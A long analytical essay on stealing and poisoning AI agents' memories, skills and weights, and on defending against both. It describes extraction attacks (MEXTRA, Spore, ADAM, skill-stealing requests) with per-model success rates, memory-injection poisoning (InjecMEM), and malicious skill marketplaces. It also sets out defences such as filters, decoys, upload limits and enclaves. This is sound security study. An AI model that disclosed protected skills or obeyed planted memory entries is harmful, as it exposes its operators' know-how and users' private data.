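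The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Cursor did improve its model through use, and the company says Composer 2.5 became the most popular model in its product (AI Engineer, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, which fits the idea that developers want access to people's work. But Cursor's measured gains from live training were only a few percent, far from an accelerating lead.

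Keeta's experience suggests that switching models can be easier than Patel predicts. It had used a leading closed model, kept the logs and used them to move to a new one. Complete replacement would cut the cost of handling an order by 70.5%, though that figure omits research and extra staff. Customer satisfaction with the new model matched that with GPT-5.4. This isn't a fair test of Patel's prediction, because GPT-5.4 was not learning from Keeta's customers. But it suggests that lock-in will depend on who holds the logs, and that a customer with a full replay buffer can retrain a new model much faster than Patel's comparison with an employee implies. Keeta still depended on an outside model to inspect conversations and write corrections.

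### More copies, and how they age

When a model learns through updates to its weights, a thief has more files to choose from. Keeta keeps the previous version as a fallback while the current one serves customers, and during an update there is also a candidate version. A company that released a model every five hours and kept every version for a week would accumulate about 33 of them. If each of a hundred large customers had its own fork and a fallback, there would be 200 sets of weights. Each would hold one customer's experience and nearly all the base model's abilities, so a thief who wanted the general abilities could steal whichever set was least well guarded.

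Each copy also becomes outdated, though. Jiang and colleagues ran all six versions of Keeta on the same simulated cases, which gives some idea of how quickly a stolen copy would fall behind.

| Version | In service (2026) | Cases completed | Conversations with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July to 11 August | 93.0% | 6.42% |
| V1 | 11 to 18 August | 93.1% | 4.35% |
| V2 | 18 to 27 August | 94.6% | 4.72% |
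| V3 | 27 August to 4 September | 95.3% | 4.47% |
| V4 | 10 to 24 September | 95.2% | 4.11% |
| V5 | 5 to 15 October | 94.1% | 1.97% |

By October, someone who stole V0 would have had about three times the owner's error rate but completed almost as many cases. Someone who stole V1 a little later would barely have fallen behind by late September, when V4 had errors in only about one fewer conversation out of 559 than V1. Most of the remaining gap opened with the last update. A defender therefore can't assume that a snapshot loses value at a steady rate, or that frequent releases mean it is losing much.

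For dangerous capabilities, falling behind the owner is the wrong thing to measure anyway. Two quantities are easily confused here:

lag = C(owner's model today) − C(stolen model today)

decay = C(stolen model on the day of the theft) − C(stolen model today)

Lag matters to a competitor, but a model that can do serious harm is just as harmful when its owner has a better one, so a victim cares about decay instead. Keeta's figures measure only lag, because every version was tested on the same simulated cases.

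How quickly a stolen model's experience goes out of date depends on how fast the world changes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes how Bosch introduced products in 25 configurations over five years, about one every ten weeks. Its models for predicting machine faults, which were not language models, had to learn each one. Knowledge of particular software flaws would likewise lose value as people fixed them, whereas the chemistry behind a dangerous substance does not change. The Bosch case also illustrates a limit on replay buffers, since factories often produce too much sensor data to keep it all.

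Owners may also slow the decay unintentionally. Keeta trains its model on failures from several versions of its policies and shows it the relevant policy each time, so that it learns to follow whichever one it is given. If that works, a thief could keep a stolen snapshot current by giving it new policies. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how well a version of the model follows policies written after its training. The thief can also resume training if he has an environment for the model to practise in and a way to tell success from failure.

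### Has learning in weights overtaken text?

Nothing published so far settles this. Transformer reported that one Anthropic researcher predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The products described here fall well short of a model that learns each customer's business from session to session. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow says learning in text is arriving first because it is cheap, easy to inspect and easy to undo, and guesses that weight updates will start where there is a lot of work with clear feedback. Keeta and Cursor both have that kind of work. Few dangerous activities involve it, although a company whose agents test thousands of clients' networks for weaknesses might come close.

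*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from Patel's site, describes the view that a model with a long enough context could hold six months of work experience and never need to change its weights. Dorovatas and colleagues reply that long contexts are costly and make models less reliable. They propose putting new experience into a memory store immediately and training it into the weights only occasionally, once enough has accumulated. Keeta similarly corrects missing facts and faulty procedures in the skill files and uses training to correct bad decisions.

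Benchmarks have mostly left out this comparison. The first version of Continual Learning Bench tested notes, conversation histories and searchable memories, but no method that updates weights, as AI Engineer points out. Keeta tried three ways to train on its 280 corrections but did not try giving them to the unchanged model as a searchable store. That experiment would be a form of the direct test suggested earlier and would take few resources.

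A fuller test would compare four copies of the model: one unchanged, one with the text store, one with updated weights, and one with both. All four would attempt new tasks of the same kind, unrelated tasks that test for forgetting, and tasks with changed rules. Weight learning would have overtaken text if the copy with updated weights clearly beat the copy with the store, kept its older abilities, and gained almost nothing from adding the store. The last condition matters most for security because, if removing the text store makes the best agent noticeably worse, some of its competence is still in files that a thief can copy in seconds and read.

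## How memory and skills can be stolen

A thief can ask an agent for its memories or skills, infer their contents by watching it work, or break into a machine that holds the files. In the simulated bank, a customer might persuade the agent to repeat its refund rules, or bring it many refund cases and note what it does each time. An intruder could copy the database directly.

An attacker can steal an agent's memories and skills by asking for them. The agent reads them in the same context as the attacker's message, so only the model's training or a filter on its answers stops it from revealing them.

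### Personal data and know-how

A stolen account number can hurt the customer it belongs to, while a stolen procedure might make someone better at a dangerous task. Much of the research on memory theft is about privacy, so a high success rate in one of these studies doesn't mean that know-how leaks as easily. A single entry can contain both private data and know-how. The log of the hotel conversation, for example, includes the customer's name and, once a reviewer has added the correction, the right way to handle a double charge.

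Some of an agent's know-how is stored in the documents and databases that its tools search. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these from the agent's own memory, such as past conversations and user preferences. To reach them, an attacker has to get the agent to choose the right tool and send it a useful query. The bank's 700 policy documents are stored this way, so a persistent customer could still extract them if the bank protected only the agent's memory store.

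### Asking for memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack that extracts other users' past queries from an agent's memory. The attacker can only send queries to the agent and read its answers. He may know only what the agent is for, or he may have worked out some details of its design by trying it. The researchers tested the attack on two agents, one for health-care records and one for online shopping, each with 200 records of earlier use. With 30 prompts, the attacker recovered 50 past queries from one agent and 26 from the other, or 25% and 13% of the records.

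The agent leaked more when its memory was larger, when it retrieved more records per query, and when it searched by similarity of spelling rather than by embeddings. An agent that retrieves four records per query can reveal at most 120 in 30 queries, and fewer if some records are retrieved more than once. Retrieving fewer records per query is therefore a simple way to limit theft, though the agent may then miss something it needs.

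MEXTRA targets users' queries because they contain private information. But each record also holds the agent's solution, which serves as a worked example for later tasks. Wang, He and colleagues note that an attacker who has the queries can easily reproduce the solutions, presumably by putting the same queries to the agent. Leaked queries could therefore expose the agent's know-how as well as users' private information, at least while the attacker still has access to the agent.

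All users shared one memory in these tests, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. If each user had a separate memory, a stranger could retrieve only their own records. Separation works well for personal data but is awkward for know-how. The bank's refund rule, for example, is useful because a lesson from one customer helps with the next.

Newer models resist MEXTRA better than GPT-4o, the model it was built for. *Spore* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested MEXTRA's prompts on five models and compared them with its own attack, also named Spore. The 560 test cases covered seven kinds of personal data, including social security numbers, addresses and SSH keys (which give access to servers). The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

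| Model | MEXTRA | Spore |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.4% | 22.0% |

In the first version of Spore's attack, the attacker sends a prompt and reads the response. The attack counts as a success if the correct value is among at most 20 candidates, which he could then try one by one, needing about five tries on average. That is realistic for a phone number, but less so for a password on a system that locks after three wrong guesses. In the second version, the attacker can also see the probabilities that some services report for alternative words. Seeing these raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 slightly, to 73.4%.

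These rates are little evidence about the theft of skills, because nobody could produce 20 candidate versions of a page of instructions and expect one to be right. Cui and colleagues also placed the personal data in the model's context, so they did not test whether an agent would have retrieved it from a store. Their results do show that a model's safety training can stop one attack completely and still fail against another. The theft of an SSH key is more than a privacy problem, because the key could open the server that holds the skills.

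Existing defences did not reliably stop Spore. A safety model that Cui and colleagues used as a detector gave MEXTRA's prompts an average risk score of about 94%, but Spore's only 11%. IGNORE, a defence other researchers developed against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, cut Spore's success rate from 35.0% to 3.2% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69.5% to 66.3% on GPT-5.4. Cui and colleagues consider filtering the model's output more promising.

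Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that measured the skill execution gap, claim even higher rates for *ADAM*. Their attacker also uses queries, and adapts them to what the memory seems to contain. They report a best success rate of 100% in tests on three agents, EHRAgent, ReAct and RAP. An attack success rate usually measures the share of attempts that worked, not the share of the memory that the attacker obtained, so even at 100% the attacker may not have extracted everything.

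Keeping users' memories separate does not protect a user whose agent relies on an attacker's tool. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the victim's agent calls a tool that the attacker runs. The agent retrieves records from its long-term memory and passes them to the tool, and the attacker uses those records to look for others he has not seen. An agent that tests networks for weaknesses might be particularly vulnerable to attacks like this, since it spends much of its time reading output from machines that other people control.

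Agents that work in teams can also leak memories to one another. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how this leakage depends on which agents can exchange messages. The researchers recommend connecting agents sparsely or in a hierarchy, keeping sensitive memory as far as possible from any agent an attacker might control, and restricting the agents that link many others.

### Decoys and summaries

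An attacker who explores a memory store searches it differently from a customer with a refund problem. *MemPot*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses this difference to catch him. Its system plants decoys in the store, which are false records that an attacker is likely to retrieve and an ordinary user is not. It then watches what each conversation retrieves and applies a statistical method known as Wald's sequential test. In simplified form, every search changes a running score by

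log [P(result | attacker) ÷ P(result | ordinary user)]

where the result is either a decoy or no decoy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoy turns up in 20% of an attacker's searches and 1% of an ordinary user's. Using natural logarithms, each decoy adds about 3.0 to the score, and each search without one subtracts about 0.2. If the owner will tolerate a false alarm for one user in a thousand and can accept missing 5% of attackers, the alarm goes off at log(0.95 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.9. Two decoys are not enough to reach that, but three within the first dozen searches are.

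*MemPot* reports an 80% increase in detection rate over earlier detectors at low false-alarm rates, which doesn't mean that it catches 80% of attackers. The decoys added no delay and did not make the agent worse at standard tasks. They suit large stores and attackers who need many searches, which in principle includes an attacker like the one in ADAM. They would do little against Spore, which needs only one query, or against someone who wants a single skill.

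Another defence is to store less. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing summaries instead of full records substantially reduced extraction and made the agent only slightly worse at personalising its answers. Summaries protect personal data better than know-how. A summary of the hotel conversation can drop the customer's name, but it has to keep the rule about filing a dispute, which is the part a thief would want. The paper also warns that agents copy information into summaries, embeddings and caches, so deleting the original record may not remove it.

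### Asking for skills

*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that explicitly target an agent's know-how, and points to a growing trade in skills. One marketplace, Claw Mart, advertises more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 in earnings for their creators. That is only about $50 per listing, so the typical skill there is not very valuable, though a few may be worth much more.

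The researchers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user who could send any message but could not see the company's files or settings. They targeted the complete SKILL.md file of find-skills, the most popular skill in a public directory. They generated 120 requests, ten of each of twelve kinds. They sent each request up to three times and scored only the response that disclosed the most. Of their several measures, the two easiest to interpret are whether the response contained the entire file, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and GPT-5.4's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the file's content the response disclosed.

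The main test ran five models in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. The table compares the plainest kind of request with the kind that produced exact copies most often on average. Each percentage comes from only ten requests.

| Model | Exact copies, plainest requests | Judged leakage, plainest requests | Exact copies, most effective kind | Judged leakage, most effective kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
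| GPT-5 | 90% | 0.99 | 80% | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 0.99 | 100% | 0.95 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 40% | 0.95 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.95 | 70% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 0.69 | 80% | 0.93 |
| Average | 48% | 0.91 | 72% | 0.95 |

The skill also leaked from two other commercial agents. Averaged over all twelve kinds of request, Claude Code running MiniMax-M2.7 produced exact copies 30% of the time, with a judged leakage of 0.84. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 produced no exact copies, but its judged leakage was 0.93. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of exact copies largely to how Codex encoded its output, not to any protection. They also extracted the skill through the ChatGPT and Claude websites, but present these as case studies and give no rates.

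The researchers used find-skills, a public skill, as a stand-in for a secret one, and in this part of the experiment they added no instruction to keep it secret. Some of the leakage may therefore have occurred because agents normally show users harmless files. The reported rates are also higher than they would be for single attempts, because they use the best of three responses. Other skills leaked to different degrees, and the most effective kind of request varied by skill.

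The researchers measured how much text leaked but did not test how well another agent performed with it. An exact copy should work as well as the original if the skill consists only of instructions. If a tenth of the content is missing, how well the copy works depends on whether the missing text is an introductory remark or a decisive value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not try to steal scripts, which they think are easier to replace than the instructions. That may often be true, but the flood-risk skill in SkillsBench was useful partly because it included code for fitting the right statistical distribution.

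### Defences before, during and after the answer

A company can try to stop skill theft before the agent receives a request, while the agent reads the skill, or after it has written a response. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence at each stage.

A separate model reads each request before it reaches the agent and blocks it if the user seems to want the contents of a skill. This detector caught all 120 attacks and allowed all 120 harmless requests about find-skills. But every attack came from the researchers' own generator, and a real attacker would keep trying new approaches until one worked. Even if real attacks were just like those in the test, a detector that misses one in 40 could still catch all 120.

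The next defence adds protective instructions to the skill itself. For the plainest requests, an instruction at the beginning reduced the average rate of exact copies from 48% to 18%, and instructions at both the beginning and the end reduced it to 22%. Judged leakage fell only to about 0.75, so the agents often gave away the content without repeating the whole file. A more detailed instruction, SkillGuard-5, lists what the model must protect, states that a user's claim of authority cannot override it, and counts paraphrases and translations as copies. It eliminated exact copies in every setting, though the agents still disclosed some of the content in other words.

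Finally, a filter compares the agent's response with the skill and blocks the response if the judged leakage is at least 0.60 or a measure of shared wording is at least 0.80. Average leakage fell from 0.91 to 0.05 for the plainest requests, and from 0.81 to 0.39 for the type the filter handled worst. The filter blocked none of the responses to harmless requests. However, it relies on the same estimate of leakage that the researchers used to evaluate it, so the reported averages were bound to fall below 0.60. It also judges each response separately, so an owner would want to track how much of the skill a user has received in total.

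Translated or reworded responses are harder to catch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on such responses. Hardly any contained an exact copy, but judged leakage before filtering was still between 0.85 and 0.96, and the filter let nearly all of this content through. They blame overly permissive thresholds, which is puzzling because leakage that high is well above the stated limit of 0.60. A thief would lose little, since his agent can presumably read the new version just as well.

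### The effect of repeated attempts

Even a strong defence may fail if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for the same result to about 3,000. That helps, but a program can easily send 3,000 messages.

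An attacker can steal a skill with one successful query, because the whole file can fit in a single response. Copying an entire memory store is harder because it takes many successful queries, and as the attack continues, more of them return records the attacker already has.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Cui and colleagues also counted how often at least one of five attempts on the same personal data succeeded, so we can use their results to check this.

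| Attack and model | One attempt | Five attempts, if independent | Five attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spore on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 99.8% | 80.2% |
| Spore on GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| Spore on Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.0% | 88.4% | 62.9% |
| MEXTRA on GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 66.5% | 53.8% |

Repeating the attack helped every time, but less than the formula predicts. Some cases probably resist an attack however often it is repeated, while others fail on the first attempt. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one skill in a hundred leaks at every attempt and the rest never do. Three hundred attempts on a randomly chosen skill would then still have only a 1% chance of success. An owner therefore needs to test his own skill many times, with varied requests, rather than rely on an average over other people's skills.

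Closing suspicious users' accounts also lowers the attacker's chance of stealing the skill. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading the company to close the account. The attacker then has a 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, chance of getting the skill before losing the account. With 30 accounts, the chance is back to about 94%. Detection is therefore much more useful if new accounts are hard to obtain, for example because the company checks its customers' identities. It is also more useful if the company responds to the first few alarms by withdrawing the skill or strengthening the filter.

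### Watching the agent work

A customer can learn from what an agent does without ever asking about its skills, and Lyu, Wu and colleagues rebuilt much of a strong agent's capability this way. The defences just described are poorly suited to this kind of theft. The customer's request is ordinary work, so it contains nothing for an input detector to block. The response contains a finished spreadsheet or a list of tool calls that may share very little wording with the skill. Decoys would not help much either, because the customer's searches look like any other customer's.

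The number of queries would not reveal a thief, since Lyu, Wu and colleagues needed an average of only one query to the strong agent for each family of tasks. Besides hiding some of the agent's work, a company could look for customers whose tasks are spread with suspicious evenness across its whole range of services, though this would miss a thief who wanted only one capability.

### Breaking in

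An organisation with a dangerous store can keep its agent away from the public, which prevents most attempts to steal the contents by questioning or watching the agent. Someone can still break in wherever the files are kept, such as the organisation's servers, a memory vendor's database, a contractor's copy of the logs, a backup or an employee's laptop. The intruder needs read access, which could come from a stolen password or key, malware or a database left open to the internet.

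An attacker who breaks in gets an exact copy, including the scripts, search phrases and trust scores that an agent might never repeat in conversation. The agent takes no part in the theft, so its training, protective instructions and output filter make no difference. Copying a thousand trajectories of four megabytes each would take a little over five minutes on the 100-megabit connection used in earlier examples. Logs are the only kind of text store large enough that their size might attract attention, but four gigabytes is about the size of a long film.

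The consequences of a theft depend more on what the intruder copies than on how much. The source code of a harness shows how an agent loads and searches its stores, and perhaps what its filters look for, but it includes the stores themselves only if the developer has packaged them together. A folder of skills contains know-how, but a thief with a weaker agent may also need the logs to close the execution gap. Stealing a database of customer conversations could be a serious privacy breach without making anyone more capable.

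A malicious program that copies an entire folder in search of passwords could also take an agent's memories, and the intruder may not know he has them. The theft spreads capability only if someone recognises the memories' value and has a model good enough to use them. The owner may never find out, since the original files are still in place and the thief can use the copy on his own machines.

Decoy entries might give an owner some evidence that a stolen store is being used. The owner could add a harmless false entry that no ordinary task would retrieve, such as a rule naming a web address that the owner controls and has published nowhere else. A later visit to that address would suggest that someone had taken the store and was using it. The lack of a visit would not show that the store was safe, because a thief could read the entries and delete the false one, or the thief's agent might never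 need it.

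## Keeping stores secure across many deployments

An intruder who has taken over a server still has to get the stolen files out. Redwood Research argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that model weights are so much larger than emails or source code that a cap on uploads might keep them in even if the attacker controlled the servers completely. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes such limits on the company's own network. Anthropic expects to tighten them until an intruder would find it very difficult to send the weights out before someone noticed.

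### Why size protects weights but not skills

If a company limits data leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte weight file takes about 11.6 days to send, while an eight-kilobyte skill takes 0.008 seconds. The other parts of an agent fall between these two. The sizes below are the estimates used earlier, with the skill and the weights rounded.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at one megabyte per second |
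|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A thousand long trajectories | 4 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| An adapter | 262 megabytes | 4.4 minutes |
| A memory store of a thousand entries | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 seconds |
| One skill | 8 kilobytes | 8 milliseconds |

A security team has time to notice the traffic, find the intruder and cut the connection during the 11.6 days it takes to transfer the weights, but nobody can react in the eight milliseconds it takes to transfer the skill. To make the skill take as long as the weights, the company would have to lower its limit to one byte every 125 seconds, and its agent would then need more than 17 hours to send a customer a 500-character reply. A limit on outgoing data only works if the data it protects is much larger than what the company has to send out anyway.

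The *Security Architecture* in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) confines each enclave for model weights to one facility. A company can't confine a store this way if its agents use it at many sites and people have to read and correct it.

Weights also stay the same between updates, so a company can put every change through a slow approval process, but a memory store may change after every conversation. Besides limits on outgoing data, Anthropic lists change management, control over the software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. These three controls don't depend on size, so a company could apply them to a store. But if an agent writes 400 lessons a week and two reviewers each spend three minutes on every lesson, review takes 40 hours a week. A company would probably reserve two-person review for a small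 library that rarely changes.

### Three places to keep a store

A developer that sells a refund agent to 200 banks could keep all the agent's lessons on its own servers, let each bank keep a separate store, or run a pool that every bank's agent reads and adds to. The entries in the table are inferred from how each arrangement works, and a careless company could do worse on any of them.

| | The developer holds the store | Each customer holds its own | Many agents share a pool |
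|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Some of the developer's staff, and the agents it runs | That customer's staff and agents | Every member's agents, and anyone who can join |
| How many copies exist | One, plus backups | At least one per customer | One, plus whatever members have downloaded |
| What one breach exposes | Every customer's lessons | One customer's lessons, and any skills the developer gave to everyone | The whole pool |
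| Can the operator trace an entry? | Yes, if it records where entries come from | Each customer can, within its own store | Only if the pool checks who its authors are |
| Can it withdraw an entry? | Yes, for all agents at once | The developer has to ask every customer | From the pool, but not from members' copies |
| Can it delete an entry for good? | Yes, with work on backups and logs | The developer can't confirm it | Probably not, once members have copied it |

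The choice between one central store and separate stores depends on whether the know-how is private to one customer or common to all of them. Suppose 200 banks each have private lessons, and each storage site has a 1% chance of a breach in a year. A central store has a 1% chance of losing all 200 banks' lessons, an average loss of two banks' lessons a year. Separate stores have the same average loss, but a single breach exposes only one bank's lessons.

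Storing a copy at every site makes theft much more likely for skills that the developer supplies to everybody, because a thief needs only one copy. If each of 200 sites has a 1% chance of a breach and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one site leaks the common skills is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, compared with 1% for a central store. The gap could be larger, since a developer can usually afford better security than its smallest customer. A sensible developer would therefore keep its most valuable common skills in its own central store and leave each bank's own lessons with the bank.

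Deletion is harder than it looks in the table, because good memory systems merge entries. The refund agent might combine a lesson from one bank with a later one about cancelled bookings. If the bank then asks for its lesson to be deleted, the developer has to know which merged rules contain it. Each entry needs an identifier, a record of who or what wrote it, and a list of the entries that went into it. Without this information, the developer may have to throw away good rules along with the bank's lesson. If the developer has already trained a model on the lesson, deleting the text doesn't undo the training.

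### Protections around the files

The simplest protection is to separate customers, so that an agent working for one bank cannot search memories stored for another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND go further and make compartments the central principle for protecting know-how. At low security levels, staff simply make a habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Higher levels add formal access lists, then separate encryption for each compartment, and finally a ban on anyone working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A company could divide a skill library in the same way, so that an agent that reviews contracts cannot open the skills for testing networks.

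Compartments, like separate memories for each user, stop lessons from spreading. The RAND researchers raise the same problem for people, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They also warn that an AI tool with broad access can reveal material from a compartment to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Compartments are useless if an agent can search all of them for any employee.

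Granting access by task further limits what an attacker can steal. The harness can give an agent the skills and passwords it needs for its current job and take them away afterwards. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends separate credentials for each skill instead of one set for the whole agent. One of its examples is a weather skill that reads a file containing all of the agent's keys. An agent with a legitimate need for a skill still reads all of it, so someone who controls that agent, or can invent a task that calls for the skill, gets it too.

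Encryption protects a store on a lost laptop or a stolen backup, provided the thief doesn't also have the key. It no longer protects an entry once the harness has decrypted it and passed it to the model. The company can also withdraw a store by destroying the key to every copy, but anyone who has already saved the decrypted text can still read it.

Logging helps a company discover a theft but doesn't prevent it. OWASP's *Security Metrics & Monitoring* lists events to collect, including when someone publishes, updates or removes a skill, when an agent uses one, and the agent's network activity and file access. The company could then notice that one account had opened 300 skills in an afternoon. But a full log of an agent's work also contains the text of every skill the agent read, so it may become a second, less guarded copy of the store. It is safer to log an entry's identifier than its contents.

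Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps" among the measures against leading state-backed hackers. In a classic canary trap, the owner gives each recipient a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy reveals its source. Eight harmless choices of wording, each with two options, produce 256 versions, enough for all 200 banks. Like the decoy entries described earlier, this helps only if the owner sees the stolen copy. A thief with copies from two banks can find many of the differences by comparing them, and having a model rewrite the skill will probably erase the rest.

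### Skills on machines that the owner doesn't control

Once a developer installs a skill on a customer's computer, the computer's administrator can normally read the skill. A hardware enclave is meant to prevent this. It is a region of memory that the processor closes off even from the operating system, so a program can run there without the computer's owner seeing inside.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, designed such a system for agents on phones and similar devices. It runs the agent's code, the model and any outside applications in separate protected virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own memory. A secret reaches the device in the following steps:

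1. The device loads publicly available software, with no secrets in it, into a protected machine.
2. The hardware and its trusted firmware sign a statement of exactly which software is running there.
3. The secret's owner checks the statement over an encrypted connection.
4. If the software is what the owner expects, the owner sends the secret material, such as a system prompt, agent code or weights.

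The protected machines then exchange data through memory that the operating system cannot read. A developer could presumably deliver skills and memories the same way as prompts. The model needs the same protection as the skill file, because it keeps a working record of the text it has processed. Abdollahi and colleagues note that an attacker who can read this record may be able to reconstruct the instructions.

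AgenTEE ran less than 5.15% slower than the same components running as ordinary programs, so speed is not a serious problem. Its security is harder to judge. It relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, and no hardware supporting that was available to buy, so the researchers used a prototype on an inexpensive circuit board. They also exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This is a large exclusion for a skill on a customer's premises, because a dishonest customer can keep the device for months and open it up.

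An enclave lowers the chance of a leak at each site but doesn't reduce the number of sites. If it cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a leak somewhere among the 200 banks would fall from 87% to about 18%, which is still far above 1%. A flaw in the chip's design would also expose every copy at once. Nor does an enclave limit what the agent discloses in its answers, so the extraction attacks described earlier would work just as well against an agent inside one.

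The alternative is to keep the skill on the developer's server and return only results. The bank's agent would describe the customer's complaint, and the server would return an instruction to file a dispute for a duplicate charge. Because no copies leave the server, the developer can correct or withdraw the skill immediately. This works best for scripts, because a server can run a complicated calculation and return one number, and it may be very hard to work out the code from that number.

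It protects written procedures less, because a customer can learn much of a procedure by watching the agent follow it, as Lyu, Wu and colleagues did. The bank also has to send details of its customers' cases to another company, and its agent stops working if the server goes down.

### False entries

Securing a store means controlling who can write to it, to prevent poisoning, as well as who can read it, to prevent theft. The arrangements that make a store easy to share also make it easy to poison. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes how an ordinary user could use queries alone to plant records that misled an agent when it later served other people. The paper recommends keeping each user's memories separate and verifying users' identities.

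Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InjecMEM* that an attacker who cannot read or edit an agent's memory store can still influence its answers on a certain topic through a single interaction. The attacker sends one message, which the agent saves like any other. The message is worded so that the memory system will retrieve it for that topic and the model will then give an answer the attacker has chosen. Both retrieval and steering the answer must succeed for the attack to work, and the researchers measured them separately on two memory systems.

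| Memory system | False entry retrieved | Chosen answer given, once retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The false entry lost influence slowly. On average, MemoryOS retrieved it for 61.4% of the first questions on the topic and 35.4% of the first fifty. Questions on other subjects were largely unaffected, so an owner who tested the agent on general tasks might not notice a problem. An attacker could also plant the entry through a tool, for example in an email that the tool fetches. Repairing the tool afterwards would not remove the entry from the agent's memory.

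These figures come from small open-weight models, and the attacker tuned the message on the same model that the agent used. A message tuned on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still worked after that model was trained further, but failed completely on the three- and fourteen-billion-parameter versions. A message tuned on two sizes at once worked on the other sizes between a third and two thirds of the time once the agent retrieved it. The results therefore matter most for agents built on popular open-weight models, and give little indication of how a leading closed model would respond.

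The attack also assumes that the store keeps the original wording of conversations. Tian and colleagues leave open whether it would work on systems that rewrite experience before saving it. The bank memory described at the start saves short rules with fixed fields after a check against the correct actions, so it should be harder to poison this way, though an attacker who could corrupt the check would find it easier.

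Skills have a similar problem on a larger scale, because people download them from strangers. OWASP describes a January 2026 campaign that used 12 publisher accounts to put 1,184 malicious skills on a public marketplace. Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. OWASP cites *Do Not Mention This to the User*, in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9%. The two studies differ in the marketplaces they covered and in their standards of proof. Neither percentage measures the risk to a typical user, which also depends on how often people download the malicious skills. At the height of the January campaign, five of the seven most downloaded skills on the marketplace were malware.

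Some of these skills write instructions into the agent's memory or identity file, and those instructions remain after the user removes the skill. As with the repaired tool, the owner has to clean up the source and also find everything that came from it. The record of origins needed for deletion is useful here too.

OWASP recommends several measures that software companies already use for ordinary code. It advises publishers to sign each skill. A signature proves who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is safe. OWASP also advises users to install an exact version and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It advises companies to keep an inventory of installed skills, copy approved ones to an internal library, and have a person approve each update.

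Fixed versions suit a library that people maintain but not a store that an agent rewrites every day. For such a store, the company could keep each new entry in a trial area that only the agent that wrote it can use, and move it to the common store once it passes tests on separate cases. The agents would learn from one another more slowly, but a false entry would at first reach only the agent that wrote it.

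Protection against theft can interfere with protection against poisoning. A bank must read a skill to check it for hidden instructions, but sealing the skill in an enclave or keeping it on a server hides it from the bank as well as from thieves. The bank then has to trust the developer's signature, or an independent reviewer whom both sides allow to read the skill. Secrecy is therefore a poor default for ordinary skills such as the duplicate-charge rule, because a company that hides them protects almost nothing and loses the easiest way to catch a bad entry.

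### Whether secrecy can last

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that technical know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, is hard to keep in one place. An idea exists in code on developers' computers, in documents and chat messages, and in the heads of everyone who has worked with it. They list 44 ways to obtain it, including bribery, talking to former employees and glancing at somebody's screen. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or over a drink. Some people would conclude, mostly from findings like these, that hiding know-how is hopeless in the long run.

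Other groups also make progress without stealing anything, so a secret may lose its value before anyone leaks it. The RAND report cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

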